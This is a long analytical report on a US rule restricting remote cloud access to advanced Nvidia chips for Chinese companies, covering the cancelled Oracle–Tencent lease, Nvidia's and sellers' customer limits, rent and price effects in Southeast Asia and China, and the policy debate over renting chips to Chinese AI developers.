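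Commerce defended its record that evening in a joint statement with the Justice Department. It said it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. According to the statement, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police.

BIS may have named the rule's authors to distance itself from the rule, or because it was told to credit the Treasury. Either way, the wording is hard to explain as routine. Wiley's alert repeats only the milder part, that BIS acted at the others' direction.

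The rule's authorship probably does not affect its validity, because Commerce issued it under its own legal powers, but it could greatly affect how the rule works. BIS has to interpret a text that other people wrote, and it normally reviews license applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Treasury has no regular part in those reviews, so the people who wanted the rule may have less say over individual leases than officials who were slower to support it.

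BIS had seemed the agency most likely to have approached Oracle before the lease was cancelled. But the Treasury and the National Security Council were already working on remote access, so officials from either could have raised the Tencent lease, with or without Commerce's support.

### China's response

Two Chinese ministries objected on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", a phrase Beijing uses for American laws that apply outside the United States. Guo promised "necessary" steps to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

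The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked Washington to return to consultations and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It did not say what the countermeasures would be or how long Washington had to respond.

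Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, pointed out that the condition left room for the summit, which was only days away. The two presidents met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but did not settle the dispute over chips. Beijing also had a practical reason to wait, because the rule pushes Chinese companies toward domestic chips, a move Guangdong's officials had asked Tencent to make.

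BIS keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders will usually learn of the first approvals or refusals only if one of the companies discloses them. By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, and a contested application normally takes longer than that. The comment period ends 29 days before landlords must comply for existing services, which gives BIS little time to change the threshold or the exceptions before then.

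## What happened to other leases and to chip supply

Oracle was one of many companies renting chips outside China to Chinese tenants. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up about 23% of China's total in 2026. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites this estimate and adds that two-thirds of the rentals are in Southeast Asia. If both figures are right, the region supplies about 15% of China's computing power.

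The Oracle lease was large relative to Southeast Asia's computing market. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that a Chinese state research institute expected the region's computing services to bring in more than $10 billion in 2026. Tencent's average rent of $1.4 billion a year would equal up to 14% of that.

### The other tenants

ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese tenant in Southeast Asia. Oracle supplies it in Malaysia, and ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British neocloud. Bridge and DayOne, the region's two biggest China-linked data center operators, depend on China mainly through ByteDance, according to Garcia Herrero. The two companies together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Oracle planned to lease space on Batam from DayOne.

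ByteDance also reportedly raised a loan for data centers in Southeast Asia. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total, which implies a loan of about $29.5 billion, four times the value of the Oracle lease.

| Chinese company | Provider or project | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia (cancelled) | about 100,000 chips, $7 billion over five years |
| Tencent | Datasection | much of 15,000 Blackwell chips, more than $1.2 billion |
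| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | not public |
| ByteDance | Nscale | nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales |
| ByteDance | TikTok's own project in Thailand | $24.8 billion |

The Thai project is an investment in servers, not a lease, and much of it may serve TikTok's videos instead of training models. Alibaba also rents chips abroad, and its cloud business, like those of Tencent and Huawei, has opened data centers for AI customers in Thailand.

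Outsiders can only estimate how much data center capacity serves Chinese companies, because owners rarely name their tenants. Garcia Herrero attributes 32% of the capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. These figures cover all kinds of data centers, including those that run online shops, so they do not measure China's share of AI chips.

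### Which leases were still running in December

Most existing leases could legally continue in early December, because the remote-access rule gives data centers that were already serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get a license. This grace period covers Tencent's use of Datasection's chips and, if it exceeds the rule's threshold, Oracle's service to ByteDance in Malaysia. If Tencent rents all 15,000 of Datasection's chips and they are B200s, they exceed the threshold 45 times over. Garcia Herrero wrote on 24 November that companies were already reviewing deals in Japan, and that the rule might also affect ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

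Some tenants had apparently left before the deadline. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites Ronit Jain, who told Bloomberg that Asia-Pacific neoclouds that sold "to Tencent and other companies" had spare capacity. Jain runs Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity. His account fits James Mitchell's statement on 18 November that Tencent was leaving some prepaid contracts. Jain did not name the neoclouds, so it is unclear which of Tencent's leases had ended.

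Tenants of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, had less time. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia then told data center operators not to host these companies, rent them space or provide them with services. The February deadline does not help Megaspeed's Chinese tenants if the company has lost the data center space they were using.

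### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia began restricting these rentals before the US government did. On 3 November the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia had never set such a limit before, and it gave the instruction orally through its sales force and regional teams, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The limit applies only to new contracts. *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that it covers all of Nvidia's customers, not only data centers in Asia.

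Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked. It argued in a statement that America could win the AI race only if its AI infrastructure won worldwide, which sounds more like an argument for selling abroad than for limiting who may use the chips. By late November Stan was saying that Nvidia itself had stated the limit, so the company may have acknowledged it by then.

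Nvidia's limit would have been a serious problem for a company like Nscale if it had covered existing business. ByteDance provided 75% of Nscale's sales, so Nscale would have had to more than triple its sales to other customers to bring ByteDance's share down to 49%. The limit would have made little difference to Oracle, which delivered more than 300,000 chips in the summer quarter alone, mostly for American customers. It therefore does not explain why Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease the same week.

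Nvidia has since begun requiring neoclouds to list their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips to the neoclouds. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to The Information and adds that Nvidia declined to comment. The lists would let Nvidia check compliance with its own limit, which had until then depended on what neoclouds chose to tell its salespeople.

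### The sellers' stricter condition

After the US rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further and told neoclouds they would not supply chips if any of the resulting capacity was for Chinese companies. CNBC reported this on 26 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The report does not establish how many sellers set this condition.

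The table compares the three limits for a neocloud that buys 10,000 B300s and has no other chips.

| Limit | Most B300s it could rent to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's, reported on 3 November | 4,900 |
| The US rule, without a license | about 200 |
| The sellers' condition | none |

A seller has good reasons to be stricter than the law. It may need a license if it knows what the buyer will do with the chips, but it cannot easily check how many of them a neocloud will later rent to Chinese tenants, or whether two data centers count as linked. A complete ban is much easier to put in a contract, and the seller loses little revenue as long as other customers are waiting for the same chips.

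The condition could matter more than the US government's license decisions. Even if BIS approved a lease of 5,000 B300s to Tencent, the neocloud would still need to buy the chips, and a seller with this condition would refuse to supply them. Leases on chips that a neocloud already owns seem unaffected, since the condition covers only capacity from new chips.

Nvidia also told server makers including Dell and Supermicro to suspend shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, an industry insider told Yicai Global on 28 November. Faisal, citing a Financial Times report, says Nvidia did so while it worked out how to comply with the rule. A halt to all shipments would affect even the American cloud companies that need no license to bring chips into these countries.

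### Unwanted chips outside China

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that had been on their way to data centers with Chinese tenants. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that three people described the offers to CNBC and two of them said the rule was the direct cause. One was Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart. A seller had told his company it was selling because of the rule.

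A few thousand chips are not many compared with the 100,000 in the Oracle lease, and they may be easy to sell. Stan cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that a new order for B300s takes 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so a buyer who takes chips from a neocloud whose deal fell through can start using them six to nine months sooner.

Owners of chips that were already running had to look for new tenants instead. Jain said data centers in the Asia-Pacific region were trying to rent their spare capacity to customers in the United States and Western Europe. On Liquid Compute's index, the rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Jain expected it to fall further. The rent was still 58% higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

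A 7% drop in rent on 10,000 B300s costs a landlord about $46 million a year, while leaving the same chips idle costs more than $52 million a month. Landlords who have lost a Chinese tenant therefore have a strong reason to accept a lower price quickly, which could push rents down further.

The rule probably does not account for the whole 7%. That change is measured from the end of October, more than two weeks before BIS released the rule, to late November, and the wider chip market was also weakening by then. Liquid Compute and GPU Mart trade in capacity and hardware, so they benefit from publicity about how much is on offer. But their accounts agree with each other and with the reports from lenders and landlords in Malaysia.

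Investors seem to have expected the displaced capacity to hurt neoclouds elsewhere. Between 13 November and the end of the month, Nebius shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave shares fell 19.9%, according to Faisal. Neither company relies mainly on Chinese tenants in Asia, but both compete for the American and European customers that Asian landlords were now approaching. Other worries about AI spending also contributed to the declines.

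The investment bank Jefferies thinks the BIS rule could cut Nvidia's 2027 data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the day after the rule's release that she expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. If she is right, Nvidia can sell most of the chips to other customers. The resale offers do not yet show whether she is, because they came from companies that had ordered chips for a particular tenant, and Nvidia's other customers may still have been waiting for theirs.

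### Higher prices inside China

While rents fell abroad, B300 servers became more expensive in China. Downing reported a price of $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before BIS released the rule. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by 26 November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, which would put the American price at about $570,000 to $680,000.

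| B300 | Earlier in the autumn | Late November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour outside China | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (24 November) | −7% |
| Price of a server in China | $2.8 million (9 November) | up to $3.4 million (26 November) | up to +21% |

The Chinese figures are rough. They are asking prices on an illegal market, and the later one is the top of a range. Downing's headline also calls the product a rack, but it was almost certainly the usual eight-chip server, because a full rack of 72 comparable chips costs at least $3 million outside China.

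Rents abroad fell and prices in China rose because the rule separated two markets that leases had connected. A Chinese company that could not buy a B300 at home used to rent one in Malaysia. Its demand raised rents abroad and kept prices in China somewhat lower. Once the company has to give up the lease, the landlord lowers the rent to find a new tenant. The company still needs computing power, so it competes for the few B300s inside China, and sellers there can charge more.

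The change was bigger in China because the market there is much smaller. Even a modest number of extra buyers can use up the chips for sale, and sellers cannot order more from Nvidia, so the price has to rise until enough buyers give up. Outside China, displaced chips join a very large stock that many other companies are bidding for.

A B300 now costs far more in China than in the United States. A buyer in China pays $3.4 million for eight chips, or $425,000 each, which is enough to rent one abroad for almost seven years at $7.19 an hour. The American price would cover about 14 to 16 months' rent.

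The price in China had already surged by 9 November, so the rule cannot have caused the first part of the increase. Chinese buyers may have been reacting to Nvidia's limit and the loss of the Oracle lease, which were both in the news that week, or preparing for a rule that the press had expected since August.

### Landlords and lenders in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia's data centers are unusually exposed to the loss of a tenant. In the United States, companies built 48% of operating capacity for their own use. In Southeast Asia the share is only 16%, according to Garcia Herrero, and the rest belongs to landlords who finance their buildings mainly with bank loans. If a large tenant leaves, the landlord may be unable to repay those loans.

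Groups of banks have jointly lent $48 billion to data centers in the region since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of the money, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion of lending to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China, but warns that this is an underestimate because data are scarce.

Lenders have already become more careful. Yicai Global reported that banks recently delayed a decision on extending loans to a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese customers, saying they needed to investigate further. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data center region, told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become more selective.

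Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The government has said all 117 approved data center projects must comply with the US rule, according to the Financial Times report that Stan summarizes.

A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one unnamed person's guess, and some of that capacity was speculative from the start. The same source said that operators reserved large amounts of electricity early, half of it for Chinese customers. They wanted to fix the price, and thought this was worthwhile even if they later had to pay a penalty for electricity they didn't use. Cancelling such a reservation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has abandoned a building.

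### What Chinese companies are doing instead

Nvidia chips that Washington permits would be the simplest replacement, but prices in China suggest that they are hard to get. Four servers with eight H200s each have about the same total processing performance as one B300 server. At IntuitionLabs' prices, the four together would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million, or up to $2.1 million with the 25% US tariff. A company that could order H200s freely would have little reason to pay $3.4 million for one B300 server. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips and Washington's case-by-case licenses both help explain why companies may be unable to order H200s freely.

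Chinese chips, which Tencent was already buying to run its models, are the main alternative. The insider who spoke to Yicai Global said that no big internet company dares to fall behind in AI, so they will build new data centers with Chinese servers in 2027 even if that is slower and less profitable.

Replacing a lease like Oracle's with Chinese chips would take far more hardware. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100, according to Garcia Herrero. Matching 100,000 H100s would therefore take between 220,000 and 400,000 of them, and connecting that many chips for training would be harder. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has limited production capacity, which AI chips share with chips for phones and cars.

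The rule applies almost everywhere, so moving to another country helps Chinese companies little. ByteDance could keep renting chips for TikTok's recommender systems, which are exempt, but not for training large language models. The United States is probably the one exception, but a Chinese company renting there would still need a cloud provider whose supplier had not set the sellers' condition. Few American cloud companies are likely to want the attention after what happened to Oracle.

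Southeast Asian landlords have also considered installing Chinese AI chips. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, told Yicai Global that operators might do this or look for customers outside China, but said the Chinese chips still needed time to mature. Landlords would also have to compete with buyers in China for the chips.

Martin Lau has so far given the clearest warning of a delay, which was about the next version of Hunyuan. Garcia Herrero expects Chinese developers in general to take longer to catch up with American ones. Companies that trained mostly on rented chips are likely to notice first, but those with leases running until 17 February still have time to finish a training run abroad and transfer the model to China.

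## The dispute over renting American chips to Chinese companies

With 100,000 H100s, Tencent could have trained a model using several times as much computing as leading Chinese developers appear to have used, though probably less than the largest American developers used in 2026. Critics of such leases argue that a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shenzhen, so controls on shipping chips do not achieve their purpose. Defenders answer that an American owner can monitor the chips and switch them off. The evidence mostly supports the critics on training, but the owner can stop a customer's future work on the chips.

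### What the chips could have trained

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, a common precision for training. A large cluster realistically averages about 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the leased chips could have performed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) treats each Nvidia B200 or B300 as equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. With those chips, the total would be almost 8 × 10^26.

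The research institute Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, as the largest known. The table compares that run with the leased chips and with Epoch AI's estimates for three other models, two of which are labeled speculative. The Kimi K3 figure is a rough calculation explained below.

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 |
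| 100,000 leased H100s for 90 days | 3 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 5 × 10^25, speculative |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3 × 10^25, if trained on 50 trillion tokens |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. If we assume Moonshot used 50 trillion tokens, the initial training took 6 × 104 billion × 50 trillion, or about 3 × 10^25 operations. The leased chips could have done ten times as many in three months, or five times Moonshot's total even if later reinforcement learning doubled it.

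No public estimate seems to exist of the computing used to train the leading American models of 2026, such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. But the amount used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run has grown at that rate since Grok 4, it reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, eight times what the leased chips could have done in 90 days.

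Tencent probably could not have used all the chips for one training run, because Oracle was to spread them over several data centers. A quarter of them at a single site could have performed about 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, still more than twice the Kimi K3 estimate. Much of the capacity would also have gone to experiments, since developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

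Five years is long enough for 20 such runs in a row, but the later ones would have mattered less. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites expert estimates that leading training runs could require millions of chips by 2030, up from about 25,000 for GPT-4. If the fivefold growth continued until mid-2028, the leased chips could then complete only about 0.5% of the largest run's computation in 90 days.

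### How much the lease would have added to China's computing power

If the chips were H100s, the lease would have given Tencent more computing power than one of China's largest AI data centers has. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, though the estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings can use, and from that how many of Huawei's Ascend chips they could hold. In a broad search, the institute found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

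The costs were also similar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of the site so far at $6.4 billion, while Tencent would have paid about $7 billion over five years, probably including electricity. Unlike Huawei, which keeps its buildings and chips, Tencent would have kept only its models. Horinger should also grow to about 104,000 H100-equivalents when another building opens in late December.

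The lease looks much smaller compared with American data centers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, so 100,000 H100s would equal about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Estimates of China's total computing power are less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the total. That implies a total of about two million, so the lease would have added about 5%. The South China Morning Post reported, as relayed by ServerNews, that foreign cloud services were providing China with the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and would provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The lease equals a tenth of the 2026 figure. The 2027 forecast came out three weeks before BIS released the remote-access rule and is now probably much too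 high.

### The case against the leases

The main argument against these rentals is that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip while renting out its computing power to the same customer. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes this argument in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls.

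The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for its November rule, arguing that models trained or run on this much computing power could help develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Tan points out that renting does not suit an autonomous weapon or a battlefield computer, which needs its chips nearby, but a rented cluster is enough to train a leading model or analyze intelligence.

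Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes a broader case for keeping China behind in AI. Its *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially if they were short of chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* connects this position with calls to slow AI development for safety. If American companies slow their own work, they will lose their lead unless China slows down too.

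Critics also make two economic arguments. One is that rented American chips help Chinese companies catch up with American developers and take their customers. The other is that rentals weaken Washington's bargaining position. Washington has used chip export licenses to obtain concessions from Beijing, including access to rare earth minerals. A license to buy an H200 is worth less to Tencent if Tencent can rent a better chip without one.

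In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) raises the related concern that American data center infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. The November rule does little about this, because a Malaysian company can still download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips for its own customers.

### The case for allowing them

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, he and other technology figures argue that controls push China towards self-reliance and that Washington would do better to keep China dependent on American computing power. CSET made a similar argument to BIS after the 2023 controls. Both Nvidia and the American companies that rent out its chips earn money from China's dependence.

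A lease fits this strategy better than a sale, because the chips stay with an American owner. Tan describes cloud access as leverage that Washington can use only once. If the United States lets Chinese companies rely on rented chips, it can cut them off when their work becomes more threatening. The forecast for 2027 supports waiting, since Chinese companies would have had almost three times as much rented capacity to lose, though they would also have had another year to train models on it.

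Another concern is that Beijing could retaliate. When Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded with broad restrictions on rare earths, although American tariffs were also a cause. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. The two governments suspended those measures, but Beijing could bring its restrictions back.

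Restrictions also reduce revenue in the countries that host the data centers, and companies there have to follow American rules about whom they may serve. Some countries may turn to Chinese chips, although Tan notes that Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

### What a landlord can see and switch off

SIIA had objected that cloud companies generally cannot see what their customers are developing. Tan writes that the companies can technically monitor customers' work but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if monitoring means measuring activity rather than reading files. Oracle could measure how many chips were busy, how much electricity they used and how much data they exchanged. If thousands of chips worked in sync for weeks, Tencent was probably training a model. But the measurements would not reveal the model's purpose,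 and a general model that writes office software can also help write malicious code.

Cloud providers do not publish even how much computing power Chinese companies rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026. As far as its author knew, they did not tell the US government either.

American intelligence agencies may be able to find out more, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the United States. This is an argument for having Chinese companies rent from Oracle instead of, say, a Japanese neocloud. But Chinese companies know about American surveillance, and Tan thinks this is the most likely reason they prefer data centers outside the United States. If they expect to be monitored, they can do their most sensitive work in China.

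Switching off the chips stops training immediately, but it cannot recover a finished model, which the tenant can download in minutes. Once the model is in China, its owner can copy it any number of times. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's parameters for anyone to download, so no government could withdraw that model now.

Even an unfinished model can be useful. Developers save copies of it throughout training so that a broken machine doesn't ruin the whole run. Tencent could have downloaded these copies regularly and resumed training elsewhere, but only if it had enough other chips.

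A cloud provider therefore has much more control over a company that uses leased chips to serve customers than over one that trains models on them. If Oracle cut off a chatbot's chips, the chatbot would stop working or slow down within seconds. Tencent mainly wanted the chips for training, but Oracle's cancellation still came early enough to matter because few or none of the chips appear to have been running.

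American companies do earn money from these rentals, but that argument is weak in this case because Oracle's profit would have been small. Chips were scarce when Oracle turned Tencent away, and another customer would probably have rented the same ones, so American companies lost little. A restriction costs them more when there is a surplus of chips, as there was by late November.

### Whether earlier controls slowed Chinese developers

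Chinese executives say that restrictions on chips have constrained their companies. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company did not have the "luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). Her remark also supports Huang's argument, because methods developed during a shortage remain useful afterwards.

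Test results do not settle the question. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated from preliminary results that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July. On another index, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. Both estimates predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6, so they are probably out of date.

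The gap had not clearly widened under the controls, but it might have closed without them. Chinese developers also had major ways around the controls. Some chips were smuggled, and according to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The results therefore don't show how Chinese developers would have done without rentals.

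Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, further complicates the comparison because it can save a developer much of the computing needed to find good methods on its own. scaling01 thinks distillation explains at least part of China's recent progress, but could not measure how much.

A gap in months also doesn't measure how many people a developer can serve. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips to run them on, that company can serve far more people.

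*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind. That would be two months more than the average since 2023 and about four more than Kimi K3's gap in July. Besides the rule, Ahmed points to immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation as causes.

### Whether refusal speeds up China's chip industry

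Chinese chip output is growing, but from a very low level. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in September that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, because Nvidia is growing faster.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. The Oracle lease alone would have equaled between a quarter and two-thirds of that output.

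More orders cannot quickly change this, because Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. After that, the speed of each chip becomes the bigger problem. A former Oracle tenant that turns to Huawei may just take chips that another Chinese company would have bought.

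Huang's argument is more persuasive for software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for training for at least the next few years. As long as Tencent can rent Nvidia chips, its engineers have little reason to spend months fixing Huawei's software. Without the rentals, they have to do that work, and other Chinese companies may benefit from it.

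The Institute for Progress argues that selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to slow the country's own chip industry. The argument probably applies to leases too, since Beijing was already pressing companies to buy Chinese chips while they could still rent American ones.

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under each of two policies. In the first, Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington strictly enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and stops licensing H200s for China.

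| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

It favors Huang's argument to assume that strict controls made Chinese chip output grow quickly, while rentals would have kept it growing slowly. Even then, based on these figures, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the lead in 2027 would be much larger under strict controls. Huang's argument would have to rest on the years after 2030, when China would have a stronger chip industry of its own and Washington would have less influence over it.

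How much the earlier years matter depends on how AI develops. Developers already use AI to help build new models. According to Rhodium Group, the central disagreement is whether the first country with models that can build their successors without human help would gain a decisive lead. If it would, and if such models are close, a larger lead in 2027 could outweigh almost any later disadvantage. If progress stays gradual, China's long-term dependence on American chips matters more.

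### Positions in between

Many of the proposed compromises would have allowed some version of the Oracle lease. Tan suggests strict customer checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with an audit when a customer rents more than a certain amount of computing power. The checks would have changed little, because Tencent was on a different list, the Pentagon's list of military companies, and Oracle already knew who its customer was. But a lease of 100,000 chips would surely have triggered an audit.

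A customer can evade such checks by renting through shell companies, disguising its location or dividing a training run among several providers. BIS would depend heavily on the cloud companies to detect evasion, because it already has too few staff to enforce the controls on hardware.

A requirement to report large rentals would have been even less burdensome. Oracle would have told BIS about the lease when it signed, and officials could have objected before Tencent paid or Oracle ordered hardware. Reports from every provider would also have shown the government how much computing power Chinese companies were renting, although they would not have stopped Tencent from training any models.

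Tan also suggests reviewing only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Suppose BIS set the limit at 10^26 operations in 90 days, which takes about 32,000 H100s. The Oracle lease would have been about three times the limit if BIS counted all the sites together. But if BIS counted each site separately, Oracle could have put 25,000 chips in each of four data centers without a license.

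A limit that high would also miss smaller leases that matter to Chinese developers. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, more than half the estimate for Kimi K3. Tan considers that number of chips orders of magnitude too small to train a new leading model, which is true by American standards.

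The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose a far lower limit, equal to 758 H100s, which would need more than three years to match that estimate. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on both training and running models, and BIS gives both as its aim. The drawback is that many ordinary commercial customers need licenses too.

BIS could still approve large leases if the tenant only runs finished models. Oracle could check this fairly well from the traffic between chips, and switching off the chips would be an effective penalty. Tencent would have had little use for such a lease, because Chinese privacy law makes it hard to serve users in China from abroad. The lease might have suited a Chinese company with many customers in Southeast Asia.

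Rhodium Group modeled a policy under which Chinese companies could rent chips only from large American cloud companies. This would have been the best outcome for Oracle, which would have been one of the few permitted suppliers. Tencent would have had to move its business from Datasection to one of them. Washington would have had a few large companies to supervise instead of dozens of small ones, but Tencent could still have moved every model it finished training to China.
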